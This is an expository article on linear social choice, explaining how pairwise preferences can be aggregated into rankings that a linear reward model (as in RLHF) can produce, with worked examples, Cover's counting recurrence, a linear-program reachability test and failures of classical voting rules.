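# Aggregating pairwise preferences into a ranking that a linear model can produce

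## The task and its terms

Preference aggregation is the problem of merging several people's preferences over the same options into one collective ranking. It belongs to social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting and other collective decisions. In the classical version, the result can be any ranking of the options. In a newer version, each option has a list of numbers that describe it, and the collective ranking must come from one formula that scores every option by a weighted sum of its numbers. Such a formula can produce only some of the possible rankings, and it often cannot produce the one that a familiar voting rule would give.

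The input usually consists of pairwise comparisons. In a kidney exchange study described in *Axioms for Learning from Pairwise Comparisons* (Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia, 2020), Freedman and colleagues showed workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online job marketplace, pairs of patients' medical profiles and asked which patient should receive a kidney. They pooled the answers, computed a score for every profile and used the resulting ranking to help an exchange algorithm set priorities. Developers of language models do something similar in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People pick the better of two responses to a prompt. The developers fit a reward model, a function that gives each response a number, to those choices, and then train the language model towards responses with a high reward. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues,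 2026) points out that where people disagree because they want different things, fitting the reward model is itself a way of aggregating preferences.

### The linear model

A candidate is an option to be ranked, described by a feature vector, which is a fixed list of d numbers such as a patient's age and years on dialysis. A voter is anyone or anything whose preferences over the candidates count as input. Voters are usually people, but *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) treats principles such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness as voters, each ranking responses by how well they adhere to it. The profile is the collection of all the voters' rankings.

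The output is a single parameter vector θ, a list of d weights. A candidate's reward is the dot product of θ with its feature vector x, which means multiplying each feature by its weight and adding up:

r(x) = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + … + θ_d x_d

Sorting the candidates from highest to lowest reward gives the ranking that θ induces. For any two candidates a and b, θ ranks a above b exactly when its dot product with the difference vector x_a − x_b is positive. The parameter vectors under which a and b tie form a hyperplane through the origin (a line, if there are two features), perpendicular to the difference vector. This hyperplane separates the parameter vectors that rank a higher from those that rank b higher. The hyperplanes for all pairs of candidates cut the space of parameter vectors into wedge-shaped regions. All the vectors inside one region induce the same ranking, so doubling θ doesn't change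 the ranking, while crossing a hyperplane reverses the order of that hyperplane's pair.

A ranking is reachable if some θ induces it without ties. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024), which set up this model and named it linear social choice, calls such rankings "feasible". The definition excludes ties because the all-zero vector gives every candidate a reward of 0, so it would induce every ranking if a tie counted as agreement. A small example from *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) shows how few rankings can be reachable. Three candidates have a single feature each, with values 0, 1 and 2. A positive θ ranks them 2, 1, 0 and a negative θ ranks them 0, 1, 2. The other four possible rankings are unreachable. When candidates far outnumber features, nearly all rankings are unreachable.

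A linear rank aggregation rule takes a profile and always outputs a reachable ranking. A rule could instead output θ itself, and Ge and colleagues treat the two as interchangeable because the properties they study concern only the order of the candidates. In RLHF, the sizes of the reward gaps also matter. Halpern and colleagues note that even a small gap between two responses can shift a large amount of probability from one to the other if later training optimizes strongly for the reward.

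### Why the score is linear

Most uses require a ranking that extends beyond the candidates people happened to compare. A language model can give a practically unlimited number of responses, and the feedback covers a sparse sample of them. Halpern and colleagues say a reward model has to generalise to unseen responses, to unseen prompts, and from the sampled annotators to the wider population of users. If every candidate had its own freely chosen score, a new candidate would have none, whereas a parameter vector assigns a reward to anything with a feature vector. Nasipuri and colleagues allow each candidate a small correction on top of its linear reward, but nobody can compute that correction for a response that was not in the data.

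The reason for using a linear formula, rather than some other formula on the features, comes from how reward models are built. A network turns a prompt and a response into a long list of numbers, the embedding, and a last step combines those numbers linearly into a reward. Freezing the network and training only the last step amounts to choosing a parameter vector, with the embedding as the feature vector. Ge and colleagues justify their model this way. Hollender and Kraiczy add the Linear Representation Hypothesis, the conjecture that some high-level concepts correspond approximately to directions in a learned embedding. If helpfulness is such a direction, then a voter that stands for helpfulness is also a parameter vector. They call this a simplifying assumption and find it more realistic for a handful of principles than for the human raters of ordinary RLHF. Neither argument covers training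 that also changes the embedding, since the features then change along with the weights.

### What the voters submit

Ge and colleagues assume throughout that each voter's ranking is reachable, meaning that it is induced by some parameter vector θ, which the rule never observes. This amounts to assuming that the features capture whatever the voters care about. A voter who judges responses partly by a quality missing from the features may well submit a ranking that no θ induces.

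The assumption that every voter's ballot is reachable guarantees that at least one permissible output respects every pair on which all voters agree, because any single voter's ballot does so. Without the assumption, there may be no such output. Nasipuri and colleagues drop it to make their approach more general, but their rewards are then no longer strictly linear. The assumption also covers only individual ballots, so a ranking that the voters jointly support, pair by pair, can still be unreachable.

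In this model each voter submits a complete ranking, which is impractical when there are thousands of responses. Typical datasets hold a few pairwise comparisons per person. Hollender and Kraiczy therefore give each voter a set of comparisons, with a complete ranking as the special case in which the set contains every pair. Assuming complete rankings does not weaken negative results, because a rule that fails with them fails even with more information than is available in practice. Whether the assumption matters for positive results depends on the rule. Some rules need only the unanimous pairs and the direction of each majority, and both can be estimated from a sample. A simulation in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) runs one such rule on majorities estimated from between 5 and 2,000 noisy comparisons per pair.

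### Example 1

Example 1 has four candidates with two features each, and three voters. The table gives each candidate's reward under each voter's parameter vector.

| Candidate | Features | Voter 1: (2, −3) | Voter 2: (2, 1) | Voter 3: (−3, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | (1, 0) | 2 | 2 | −3 |
| b | (0, 1) | −3 | 1 | 2 |
| c | (−1, −1) | 1 | −3 | 1 |
| d | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For voter 1, candidate c earns 2·(−1) + (−3)·(−1) = 1, and the other entries follow in the same way. Reading each column from the highest reward to the lowest gives the ballots:

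- Voter 1: a ≻ c ≻ d ≻ b
- Voter 2: a ≻ b ≻ d ≻ c
- Voter 3: b ≻ c ≻ d ≻ a

An aggregation rule receives the features and these three lines, but not the parameter vectors. A majority prefers a to each of the others by two votes to one, b to c and d by the same margin, and c to d. The ranking a ≻ b ≻ c ≻ d therefore agrees with the majority on every pair.

### Five properties

Pareto optimality (PO) requires that if every voter ranks a above b, the output also ranks a above b. It looks like the weakest requirement. Example 1 contains no unanimous pair, so PO excludes nothing there. Without voter 3, the other two voters would both rank a first, and PO would require the output to do the same. In the classical setting, every standard voting method satisfies PO. Hollender and Kraiczy observe that unanimity becomes less likely as the number of raters grows, so PO matters most when there are few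 voters, such as when each voter is a principle.

Pairwise majority consistency (PMC) requires a rule to output the majority ranking, the one that agrees with the majority on every pair, whenever that ranking exists and is reachable. It may not exist, because majorities can prefer a to b, b to c and c to a. In Example 1 it exists but is not reachable. The features of a, b and c add up to (0, 0), so their rewards add up to 0 under every θ, and d, whose reward is always 0, cannot rank below all three. PMC therefore does not restrict the output in this example. Hollender and Kraiczy, like Nasipuri and colleagues, define PMC without the reachability condition, and Example 1 proves that no linear rule can satisfy that stricter form.

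Whether a rule should always follow the majority ranking is open to dispute. Noothigattu and colleagues consider comparisons in which a beats b by 3 to 2, a beats c by 3 to 2, and b beats c by 10 to 1. PMC requires the ranking a ≻ b ≻ c. The Bradley-Terry fit, a standard statistical method that picks the scores under which the observed choices are most probable, puts b first. They do not regard this as pathological, because the method overrides the narrow majority for a over b to reflect the strong preference for b over c.

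Majority consistency requires the output to rank a candidate first if more than half the voters do. In Example 1, two of the three voters rank a first, so the output must too. The definition needs no condition about reachability, because those voters' ballots are themselves reachable rankings with a first.

Winner monotonicity requires that raising the winner on a ballot never unseats it. If a rule ranks b first in Example 1, and voter 2 then swaps the top two candidates to submit b ≻ a ≻ d ≻ c, which the vector (1, 2) induces, the rule must still rank b first. The assumption that ballots are reachable limits how often the property applies. For instance, voter 3 cannot raise a while keeping the others in order, because voter 3 ranks a last, directly below d, and any such raise would put d last and make the ballot unreachable.

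Separability requires that if two profiles over the same candidates give the same output ranking, the combined profile gives that ranking too. If a hospital gets a ≻ b ≻ d ≻ c from its doctors and again from its nurses, it should get the same ranking from the two groups combined. Ge and colleagues use this version. Noothigattu and colleagues use a more demanding one that applies to each pair: if both outputs place a above b, the merged output must do so as well, even if the outputs otherwise differ. In their example, a beats c by 6 to 4 in each of two datasets. In the first, c also beats b by 100 to 1; in the second, b also beats a by 100 to 1. Each dataset alone supports a over c, so the merged output must place a above c, even though the combined data contain overwhelming evidence for c over b and for b over a, and only a slim margin for a over c.

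### Why properties and not the true ranking

An older way to judge a voting rule is by how well it finds the truth. In the eighteenth century, the marquis de Condorcet proposed treating each vote as a noisy estimate of a correct ranking, so that a good rule outputs the ranking most likely to be correct given the votes. Much of machine learning has inherited this view. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) write in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* that RLHF methods assume one true reward function, which human choices reflect with some noise. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that such methods have worked well in practice where evaluators largely agree.

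The noise model fits badly when voters differ in their values. Two people who disagree about which patient should get the kidney may both have read the profiles correctly but weighed age against need differently. In that case, neither has made a mistake that more data could reveal. Noothigattu and colleagues argue that the noise model assumes one decision maker with an imprecise sense of the options, and that pooling many people's answers into one dataset undermines this assumption.

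Without a true ranking, we need another way to choose between rules, because they can disagree. Conitzer and colleagues give a profile of 23 voters and three candidates for which three well-known voting methods produce different rankings, each with a different candidate on top. Social choice theorists usually list properties that a fair procedure should have and prove which rules have them. This approach goes back to Kenneth Arrow, who showed in 1951 that a few such properties can be impossible to satisfy together unless one voter dictates the result. A list of properties therefore helps us compare rules, but we shouldn't expect one rule to satisfy every property that sounds reasonable.

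Noothigattu and colleagues applied this approach to scores fitted to pairwise comparisons. They worked without features, so each candidate could take any score. They proved that, under mild conditions, a large class of statistical fits that includes Bradley-Terry satisfies a version of PO and a strong form of monotonicity but violates PMC and separability. Ge and colleagues then required the scores to be linear in the candidates' features. Under that restriction, the Bradley-Terry fit also violates PO.

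## Testing which rankings a linear model can produce

A linear rank aggregation rule must output a reachable ranking, whatever the voters submit. The candidates' feature vectors alone determine which rankings are reachable. Mathematicians have known how to count them exactly since the 1960s, and a computer can test whether a given ranking is reachable.

### One cell for each ranking

In the earlier example of three candidates with the single feature values 0, 1 and 2, only two of the six rankings are reachable. The reward gaps are θ, θ and 2θ, so all three pairs tie at θ = 0. That point splits the parameter line into two cells, the positive and the negative numbers.

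With more features, the hyperplanes of different pairs usually point in different directions and create more cells. All vectors in a cell produce the same ranking. Two vectors in different cells are on opposite sides of at least one hyperplane, so they order at least one pair differently. Each reachable ranking therefore corresponds to exactly one cell, and we can count rankings by counting cells.

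With two features, we can find all the cells by turning θ through a full circle and noting which pair swaps places at each line. The six pairs in Example 1 have six different lines. The table follows θ through half a turn, anticlockwise from the direction (1, 0).

| Direction of θ | Ranking | Next pair to swap |
|---|---|---|
| 0° to 45° | a ≻ b ≻ d ≻ c | a and b |
| 45° to 90° | b ≻ a ≻ d ≻ c | a and d |
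| 90° to 117° | b ≻ d ≻ a ≻ c | a and c |
| 117° to 135° | b ≻ d ≻ c ≻ a | c and d |
| 135° to 153° | b ≻ c ≻ d ≻ a | b and c |
| 153° to 180° | c ≻ b ≻ d ≻ a | b and d |

Replacing θ by −θ reverses every ranking, so the other half turn produces the same six rankings in reverse. A linear model can therefore produce 12 of the 24 possible rankings. Voter 2's ballot is in the top row and voter 3's is in the fifth. Voter 1's ballot, a ≻ c ≻ d ≻ b, is the reverse of the ranking in the fourth row.

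### Cover's count

Cover (1967), in *The Number of Linearly Inducible Orderings of Points in d-Space*, asked in how many ways an art judge can rank paintings by forming weighted averages of their numerical attributes. Write Q(m, d) for the number of reachable rankings of m candidates with d features. The answer is a recurrence:

Q(m+1, d) = Q(m, d) + m · Q(m, d−1)

The starting values are Q(2, d) = 2, because two candidates have only two orders, and Q(m, 1) = 2, because a single feature allows only one order and its reverse.

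The recurrence follows from adding one candidate to m candidates that already cut the parameter space into Q(m, d) cells. The new candidate forms a pair with each of the m old ones, which adds m hyperplanes. Each new hyperplane has one dimension fewer than the parameter space. The old hyperplanes cut it into Q(m, d−1) pieces, just as m candidates would cut a parameter space for d−1 features. Each piece splits one old cell in two.

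No two new hyperplanes cross inside a cell. Where two of them meet, the new candidate ties with two old candidates, so those two also tie with each other. Their intersection therefore lies on an old hyperplane, which is a cell boundary. In total, the new candidate adds m · Q(m, d−1) cells.

For three candidates in the plane, Q(3, 2) = 2 + 2·2 = 6, so all six rankings are possible. For four, Q(4, 2) = 6 + 3·2 = 12, as in Example 1. For ten candidates with three features, Q(10, 3) = Q(9, 3) + 9·Q(9, 2) = 1,094 + 9·72 = 1,742. Smith (2014) rediscovered the recurrence and computed a large table of values. The following figures for ten candidates come from that table, with percentages given as shares of all 3,628,800 rankings.

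| Features | Reachable rankings of ten candidates | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.00006% |
| 2 | 90 | 0.0025% |
| 3 | 1,742 | 0.048% |
| 4 | 18,990 | 0.52% |
| 5 | 128,288 | 3.5% |
| 6 | 557,640 | 15% |
| 7 | 1,575,648 | 43% |
| 8 | 2,903,040 | 80% |
| 9 | 3,628,800 | 100% |

Cover assumed that the candidates are in general position. In two dimensions this means that no three lie on a line, and in three dimensions it also means that no four lie on a plane. The assumption is not quite strong enough. Suppose four candidates are at the corners of a square, at north (0, 1), east (1, 0), south (0, −1) and west (−1, 0). No three lie on a line, but opposite sides of the square are parallel, so the pairs on those sides tie along the same line of weights. Only four of the six tie lines are distinct, which leaves 8 reachable rankings, as Padrol and Philippe (2021) show in *Sweeps, polytopes, oriented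 matroids, and allowable graphs of permutations*.

The exact count therefore also requires that no such parallels exist. Exact parallels are rare with continuous features but common with yes-or-no features. Cover's number is an upper limit in every case.

A cruder limit that is easier to remember is that a linear model can produce no more than m^(2d) rankings of m candidates. *Curse of "Low" Dimensionality in Recommender Systems* (Ohsaka and Togashi, 2023) derives this by counting the m(m−1)/2 pairs of candidates and applying a standard limit on the number of cells that this many hyperplanes through one point can create. Ge and colleagues state the limit as m^O(d), meaning m raised to some constant multiple of d.

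The limit m^(2d) is loose. For ten candidates and three features it is a million, but the true count is 1,742. It still explains the pattern in the table, because for a fixed number of features the limit is a polynomial in m, while the number of all rankings, m!, grows faster than any polynomial.

### The linear-program test

The number of reachable rankings does not determine which rankings are reachable. Cover compared two arrangements of four points in the plane, each with 12 reachable rankings. Any of the points can come first if they are the corners of a convex quadrilateral, but a point inside the triangle formed by the other three, such as d in Example 1, can never come first.

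To test a particular ranking c₁ ≻ c₂ ≻ … ≻ c_m, Ge and colleagues look for a parameter vector θ whose reward gap is at least 1 between each candidate and the next:

θ · (x_{c_i} − x_{c_{i+1}}) ≥ 1, for i = 1, …, m−1

Every condition is a linear inequality in the d weights of θ, so finding weights that satisfy all the conditions is a linear program, which standard software solves efficiently. The ranking is reachable if and only if a solution exists, and any solution is a parameter vector that induces the ranking.

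Checking neighbours is enough because gaps add up. If c₁ scores at least 1 above c₂, and c₂ at least 1 above c₃, then c₁ scores at least 2 above c₃. Linear programs can't include the strict condition "greater than 0", so the test requires a minimum gap, and any positive number would work as well as 1. For example, if θ induces the ranking and its smallest gap is 0.01, then 100θ induces the same ranking with every gap at least 1. Requiring a positive gap also excludes the all-zero vector.

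For the ranking a ≻ b ≻ d ≻ c in Example 1, the conditions are:

- a above b: θ₁ − θ₂ ≥ 1
- b above d: θ₂ ≥ 1
- d above c: θ₁ + θ₂ ≥ 1

The vector (2, 1) satisfies all three conditions. For the majority ranking a ≻ b ≻ c ≻ d, the conditions are θ₁ − θ₂ ≥ 1, θ₁ + 2θ₂ ≥ 1 and −θ₁ − θ₂ ≥ 1, and no vector satisfies all three.

Ge and colleagues point out that the test works for any list of comparisons, not just a complete ranking. For example, we can test whether a linear model can produce a ranking that respects every pairwise preference on which all voters agree. One aggregation rule builds its entire output by running this test repeatedly.

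The test remains practical for very large problems. *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* (Finlayson, Grivas et al., 2026) applied it to the last step of language models, which has the same linear form. Each token (a word or part of a word) has a fixed feature vector, and the model's internal state serves as θ when the model ranks possible next tokens. With 100,352 tokens and 4,096 features, a commercial solver took two to three minutes per test. Rounding errors can matter at such sizes. In a smaller model, the solver sometimes rejected a ranking that the model had produced.

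### Proving that a ranking is unreachable

When no suitable θ exists, there is a short proof of the fact, which anyone can check by addition. It consists of a weight for each difference vector in the test. The weights must be zero or positive, at least one must be positive, and the weighted difference vectors must add up to zero. For the majority ranking in Example 1, the weights 1, 2 and 3 work:

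1·(x_a − x_b) + 2·(x_b − x_c) + 3·(x_c − x_d) = (1, −1) + (2, 4) + (−3, −3) = (0, 0)

If some θ produced a gap of at least 1 for each pair, the same weighted sum of the gaps would be at least 1 + 2 + 3 = 6. But that sum is the dot product of θ with (0, 0), which is 0. So no such θ exists.

Farkas's lemma, a basic theorem about linear inequalities, guarantees that every unreachable ranking has a proof of this kind. To see why, consider all the weighted averages of the difference vectors. If the origin is not among them, let p be the average closest to the origin. Every difference vector has a positive dot product with p, since otherwise we could move from p towards that vector and get closer to the origin. So θ = p induces the ranking. If a ranking is unreachable, the origin must therefore be one of the averages, and the weights that produce it are the proof.

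Nasipuri and colleagues use Gordan's theorem, a close relative of the lemma, and read the weights as a flow from each higher-ranked candidate to a lower-ranked one. In the example, 1 unit flows from a to b, 2 from b to c and 3 from c to d. Candidates a, b and c each send out 1 unit more than they receive, and d receives 3. Collecting the terms for each candidate in the weighted sum gives x_a + x_b + x_c = 3x_d.

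An equal mixture of a, b and c has the same features as d, so d can't rank below all three. Every unreachable ranking contains such a conflict between two mixtures with identical features. Comparisons taken from majority votes can also fail because the majorities form a cycle. The difference vectors around the cycle then sum to zero with equal weights, whatever the features are.

### The convex-hull check

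One common conflict is easy to spot without a linear program. In a ranking without ties, a linear model can't put a candidate first or last if it lies in the convex hull of the others. A candidate is in the hull if its feature vector is a weighted average of theirs, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. Because rewards are linear, the candidate's reward is then the same weighted average of the others' rewards, so it can't be higher than the highest of them or lower than the lowest.

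Conversely, if a candidate lies outside the convex hull of the others, some hyperplane separates it from them. A θ perpendicular to that hyperplane and pointing towards the candidate ranks it first, and −θ ranks it last.

In Example 1, d is the average of a, b and c, so it can't be first or last. This excludes 12 of the 24 rankings. By Cover's count, 12 are reachable, so every ranking with d second or third is reachable. All three voters place d third, but the majority ranking places it last. Smith describes the same arrangement in higher dimensions, with d+1 candidates at the corners of a regular figure and one more at its centre, where d is now the number of features. The centre can take any place except first and last, which leaves d · (d+1)! rankings. With eight features this is 8 · 9! = 2,903,040, the number in the table above.

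Similarly, the top k candidates in a reachable ranking must have a hull that doesn't overlap with the hull of the rest. Passing this check for every k is not sufficient, as the square shows. In the ranking west ≻ north ≻ east ≻ south, a straight line can separate the top one, two or three candidates from the rest. But west is above north only if θ₁ + θ₂ is negative, and east is above south only if θ₁ + θ₂ is positive. Padrol and Philippe call such an order a pseudo-sweep. Changing θ slightly along the way could produce it, but no single θ does. Hull checks can therefore rule a ranking out, but confirming that a ranking is reachable requires the linear program.

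In high dimensions, checking whether a single candidate is a corner of the hull rarely rules it out. Finlayson and colleagues note that almost all points in a random set then tend to be corners, even if the points greatly outnumber the dimensions. Most candidates can therefore come first under some θ, but a linear model still limits the possible orders over longer stretches of the ranking. In Finlayson and colleagues' simulation with 10,000 random candidates and 100 features, a randomly chosen order for the top 9 places was usually reachable, while one for the top 16 rarely was. Real embeddings aren't random, so these thresholds won't apply to them exactly.

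### When the restriction disappears

A linear model can produce every ranking exactly when the feature vectors are affinely independent, meaning that none of them lies on the line, plane or higher-dimensional flat through any of the others. If they are, we can choose the reward differences freely and some θ will produce them. If they are not, there are two separate groups of candidates whose feature vectors have the same weighted average for some choice of weights, and no θ can rank all of one group above all of the other. In d dimensions, at most d+1 points can be affinely independent (two on a line, three in a plane, four in three-dimensional space).

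With ten candidates and eight features, a linear model can still produce 80% of the possible rankings. Nasipuri and colleagues therefore overstate the restriction when they write that a model with d features cannot produce most rankings as soon as there are more than d+1 candidates. The restriction does soon become severe as more candidates are added.

Cover showed that the share of rankings of m candidates reachable with d features equals the probability of getting at most d−1 tails from m−2 coins whose chances of heads are 1/3, 1/4 and so on down to 1/m. Nearly all the coins usually land tails, so a typical ranking is reachable only when d is almost as large as m. With 1,000 candidates, the expected number of tails is about 992, so it takes about 993 features to reach half of the rankings.

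When candidates far outnumber features, the share of all rankings that a linear model can produce is close to zero. For 32,000 tokens and 400 features, Finlayson and colleagues calculate that about 4.4 × 10^2608 rankings are reachable, out of a total that has some 130,000 digits. Which rankings are reachable then depends on tiny details of the features. They took 100 rankings of 50,304 tokens from a model with 512 features and trained the model for one more step, which changed no weight by more than about 0.0001. After that step, none of the 100 complete rankings was still reachable.

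The reverse problem is to design the features so that a linear model can produce a desired set of rankings. Testing a ranking against known features is easy, but Finlayson and colleagues prove that designing the features is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves all large cases in a reasonable time. When they tried to fit 64 features to 128 candidates by gradual adjustment, the search generally failed for sets of more than 50 rankings.

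Ge and colleagues assume that a linear model can produce every voter's ballot. Nasipuri and colleagues object that this limits each voter to at most m^O(d) of the m! possible ballots. A few comparisons from one person can refute the assumption if the linear program finds that no θ fits them, but confirming it would require that person's complete ranking.

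## What happens when standard voting rules are applied

A linear model can produce 12 of the 24 rankings of the four candidates in Example 1, including all three ballots. Four standard voting rules can combine these ballots into a collective ranking. Three of them produce a ranking outside those 12, and the fourth may too, depending on how it breaks a tie.

### Four rules on Example 1

Plurality gives a candidate one point for each ballot that ranks it first. The Borda rule gives a candidate one point for each candidate ranked below it on each ballot, so a ballot with four candidates awards 3, 2, 1 and 0 points from top to bottom. The Copeland rule gives a candidate one point for each other candidate it beats, meaning that more than half the voters prefer it to that candidate. All three rules then sort the candidates by score.

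The Kemeny rule considers every possible ranking and outputs the one with the fewest disagreements. It counts one disagreement each time a voter orders a pair of candidates differently from the ranking. It does not assign scores to candidates.

| Candidate | First places | Borda score | Copeland score |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2 | 3 + 3 + 0 = 6 | 3 |
| b | 1 | 0 + 2 + 3 = 5 | 2 |
| c | 0 | 2 + 0 + 2 = 4 | 1 |
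| d | 0 | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 | 0 |

Borda, Copeland and Kemeny all give a ≻ b ≻ c ≻ d. Under Kemeny, this ranking has six disagreements, because one of the three voters disagrees with it on each of the six pairs. Any other ranking reverses at least one pair, and each reversal adds a disagreement. But no linear model can produce a ≻ b ≻ c ≻ d here, because it puts d last.

Under plurality, c and d tie because neither has any first-place votes. Breaking the tie in favor of c gives the same unreachable ranking, while breaking it in favor of d gives a ≻ b ≻ d ≻ c, which is reachable because it is voter 2's ballot. An arbitrary tie-break, such as alphabetical order, can therefore determine whether a linear model can produce the output.

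Borda, Copeland and Kemeny can produce different rankings from the same votes. Suppose three voters submit a ≻ b ≻ c and two submit b ≻ c ≻ a. Copeland and Kemeny output the majority ranking, a ≻ b ≻ c, but Borda puts b first with 7 points to a's 6. In the 23-voter profile that Conitzer and colleagues use, the majorities form a cycle, so every candidate has a Copeland score of 1. Borda gives C ≻ B ≻ A, and Kemeny gives B ≻ C ≻ A with 30 disagreements. In Example 1, all three rules give the same ranking, so its difficulty doesn't come from the choice of rule.

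### How reachable ballots lead to an unreachable ranking

A ranking with d last must place a, b and c above d. Each of these three comparisons has a two-to-one majority, but a different pair of voters supports each one.

| Verdict | Supporters | Opponent |
|---|---|---|
| a above d | voters 1 and 2 | voter 3 |
| b above d | voters 2 and 3 | voter 1 |
| c above d | voters 1 and 3 | voter 2 |

No voter ranks a, b and c all above d, and no reachable ballot could, because the linear model requires at least one of them to fall below d. Voter 1 ranks only b below d, voter 2 only c, and voter 3 only a, so each of these choices loses by two votes to one.

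Any two of the three verdicts are compatible. Voter 1's parameter vector produces the first and third, voter 2's the first and second, and voter 3's the second and third. Voting on each pair separately cannot reveal the conflict, which arises only when all three verdicts are combined.

Larger majorities don't prevent this. Suppose ten candidates sit at the corners of a regular figure in nine dimensions, with an eleventh at its centre. Like d, the centre can never come last, so every voter must rank at least one corner below it. If each of ten voters ranks a different corner below the centre and the other nine above it, then nine out of ten voters prefer any given corner to the centre, and the majority verdicts put the centre last. By adding features and voters, we can bring the majorities as close to 100% as we like. Only unanimous verdicts are sure to be compatible with one another in a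 linear model.

### When the majority's favourite cannot come first

In Example 1, a linear model can put a first but cannot produce the bottom of the ranking. Ge and colleagues give an instance in which the failure is at the top, which matters even if we need only a winner. It has three features, three voters and seven candidates. Candidates p₁, p₂ and p₃ are at (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), candidates n₁, n₂ and n₃ are at the opposite points, and candidate s is at (¼, ¼, ¼).

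Each voter cares mainly about one feature. With suitable numbers, their parameter vectors are (1, 0.2, 0.1), (0.2, 1, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.1, 1), which induce these ballots:

- Voter 1: p₁ ≻ s ≻ p₂ ≻ p₃ ≻ n₃ ≻ n₂ ≻ n₁
- Voter 2: p₂ ≻ s ≻ p₁ ≻ p₃ ≻ n₃ ≻ n₁ ≻ n₂
- Voter 3: p₃ ≻ s ≻ p₁ ≻ p₂ ≻ n₂ ≻ n₁ ≻ n₃

Each voter has a different favourite and ranks s second. So s beats each of p₁, p₂ and p₃ by two votes to one, and it beats n₁, n₂ and n₃ unanimously. The pairwise majorities form a ranking, s ≻ p₁ ≻ p₂ ≻ p₃ ≻ n₃ ≻ n₂ ≻ n₁. Copeland, Kemeny and Borda all produce this ranking, with Borda scores of 15, 14, 13, 12, 4, 3 and 2.

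No linear model can rank s first, because s lies in the convex hull of the six candidates on the axes.

The same effect can occur with only four candidates and two features. If we reverse the signs of all the parameter vectors in Example 1, the three ballots reverse to b ≻ d ≻ c ≻ a, c ≻ d ≻ b ≻ a and a ≻ d ≻ c ≻ b. The majority ranking is now d ≻ c ≻ b ≻ a. Again, everyone's second choice, d, is the candidate that no linear reward can rank first. A linear reward keeps rising in the direction of θ, so a compromise in the middle always scores below some more extreme candidate.

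A Condorcet winner is a candidate that beats every other candidate by majority. Copeland and Kemeny always rank a Condorcet winner first, which many theorists regard as a basic requirement for a voting rule. No linear rank aggregation rule can meet this requirement for every set of features, but such a rule can satisfy the weaker requirement of majority consistency.

### Proofs that no longer work

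In the classical setting, Borda satisfies PO. If every voter ranks x above y, every ballot gives x at least one more point than y, so x has the higher total and sorting by score places it above y.

For Copeland, suppose again that every voter ranks x above y. Any voter who prefers y to a third candidate z also prefers x to z, so x beats everyone that y beats. It also beats y, so its score is at least one higher than y's.

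Both arguments remain correct about the scores, but their last step fails because it assumes that the rule can output the order of the scores. When no linear model can produce that order, the rule must output a different ranking, which reverses some pairs. The scores don't ensure that voters disagree about those pairs. Ge and colleagues accordingly note that Borda satisfies PO in the classical setting but is not a linear rank aggregation rule.

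The argument that Kemeny ranks x above y when every voter prefers x fails at a different step. If the best ranking placed y above x, swapping the two would gain agreement from every voter on that pair and lose none overall on the candidates in between, so the original ranking could not have been the best. In a linear model, however, the swapped ranking may be unreachable, and then the original can remain the best one available.

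Even without features, plurality satisfies PO only with a tie-break that respects unanimous preferences. A candidate that every voter ranks below another has no first places, but the other may have none either, so the two can tie. In the seven-candidate instance, s ties with n₁, n₂ and n₃ at zero, although every voter ranks s above all three.

Neutrality, the requirement that a rule treat all candidates alike, is also lost. If two candidates trade names on every ballot, a neutral rule makes them trade places in the output. In Example 1, if a and d trade names, voter 2's ballot a ≻ b ≻ d ≻ c becomes d ≻ b ≻ a ≻ c. This ballot is unreachable because it ranks d first, so the renamed profile is not a permissible input.

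Allowing unreachable ballots doesn't restore neutrality. No linear rule that accepts every profile is neutral, unless all rankings are reachable. If a ranking is unreachable, some renaming turns the rule's output for any given profile into that ranking. A neutral rule would have to output it for the renamed profile, which a linear rule cannot do.

A weaker symmetry can still hold. In Example 1, the reachable rankings are exactly those with d second or third, so renaming a, b and c among themselves always turns a reachable ranking into another reachable ranking, and a rule can still treat those three alike. The inequality between candidates comes from their positions, not their names. In Example 1, d can never come first, whatever the voters submit, but a rule that moves each feature vector along with its name gives the same result under any labels. Proofs in voting theory that rename the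 candidates to reduce several cases to one may therefore fail in a linear model.

### Restricting the ballots

Assuming that every ballot is reachable restricts which ballots voters can cast. Social choice theorists have studied such restrictions since the 1940s, usually because they make aggregation easier. Hollender and Kraiczy regard this literature as the closest classical counterpart to linear preferences.

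The best-known case is single-peaked preferences, which Duncan Black described in 1948. The candidates lie along an axis, such as possible tax rates, and each voter has a favourite point and likes candidates less the further they lie from it on either side. *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (Elkind, Lackner and Peters, 2022) surveys the benefits, including that majority preferences cannot form a cycle. Some voting rules also give voters no reason to misreport their preferences, many impossibility theorems no longer apply, and several rules that are hard to compute in general become easier to compute.

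Restricting voters to reachable ballots helps much less. If three candidates do not lie on one line, a linear model can produce all six rankings of them, so three voters with reachable ballots can create a cycle in which x beats y, y beats z and z beats x. The features alone exclude such cycles only if all candidates lie on one line, which leaves a single ranking and its reverse. Elkind and colleagues report a similar limit for voters who prefer the candidate closer to them in space, where cycles are impossible in one dimension but possible in two or more.

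Arrow's impossibility theorem also holds if no three candidates lie on a line. If a linear rule respects unanimous preferences and orders any two candidates based only on how the voters order those two, it must copy one fixed voter's ballot. The proof considers three candidates at a time and needs only that voters can rank any three in every possible order, which reachable ballots allow.

With two features, the majority ranking is reachable if the number of voters is odd and their parameter vectors all point into the same half-plane. As θ turns through that half-plane, each pair of candidates swaps places at most once. If we order the voters by the direction of their vectors, the middle voter therefore agrees with the majority on every pair. The majority ranking is that voter's ballot, which a linear model can produce. Puppe and Slinko (2015), in *Condorcet Domains, Median Graphs and the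 Single-Crossing Property*, show that such a representative voter exists only for sets of ballots that can be ordered so that each pair swaps at most once, apart from one special case with four ballots.

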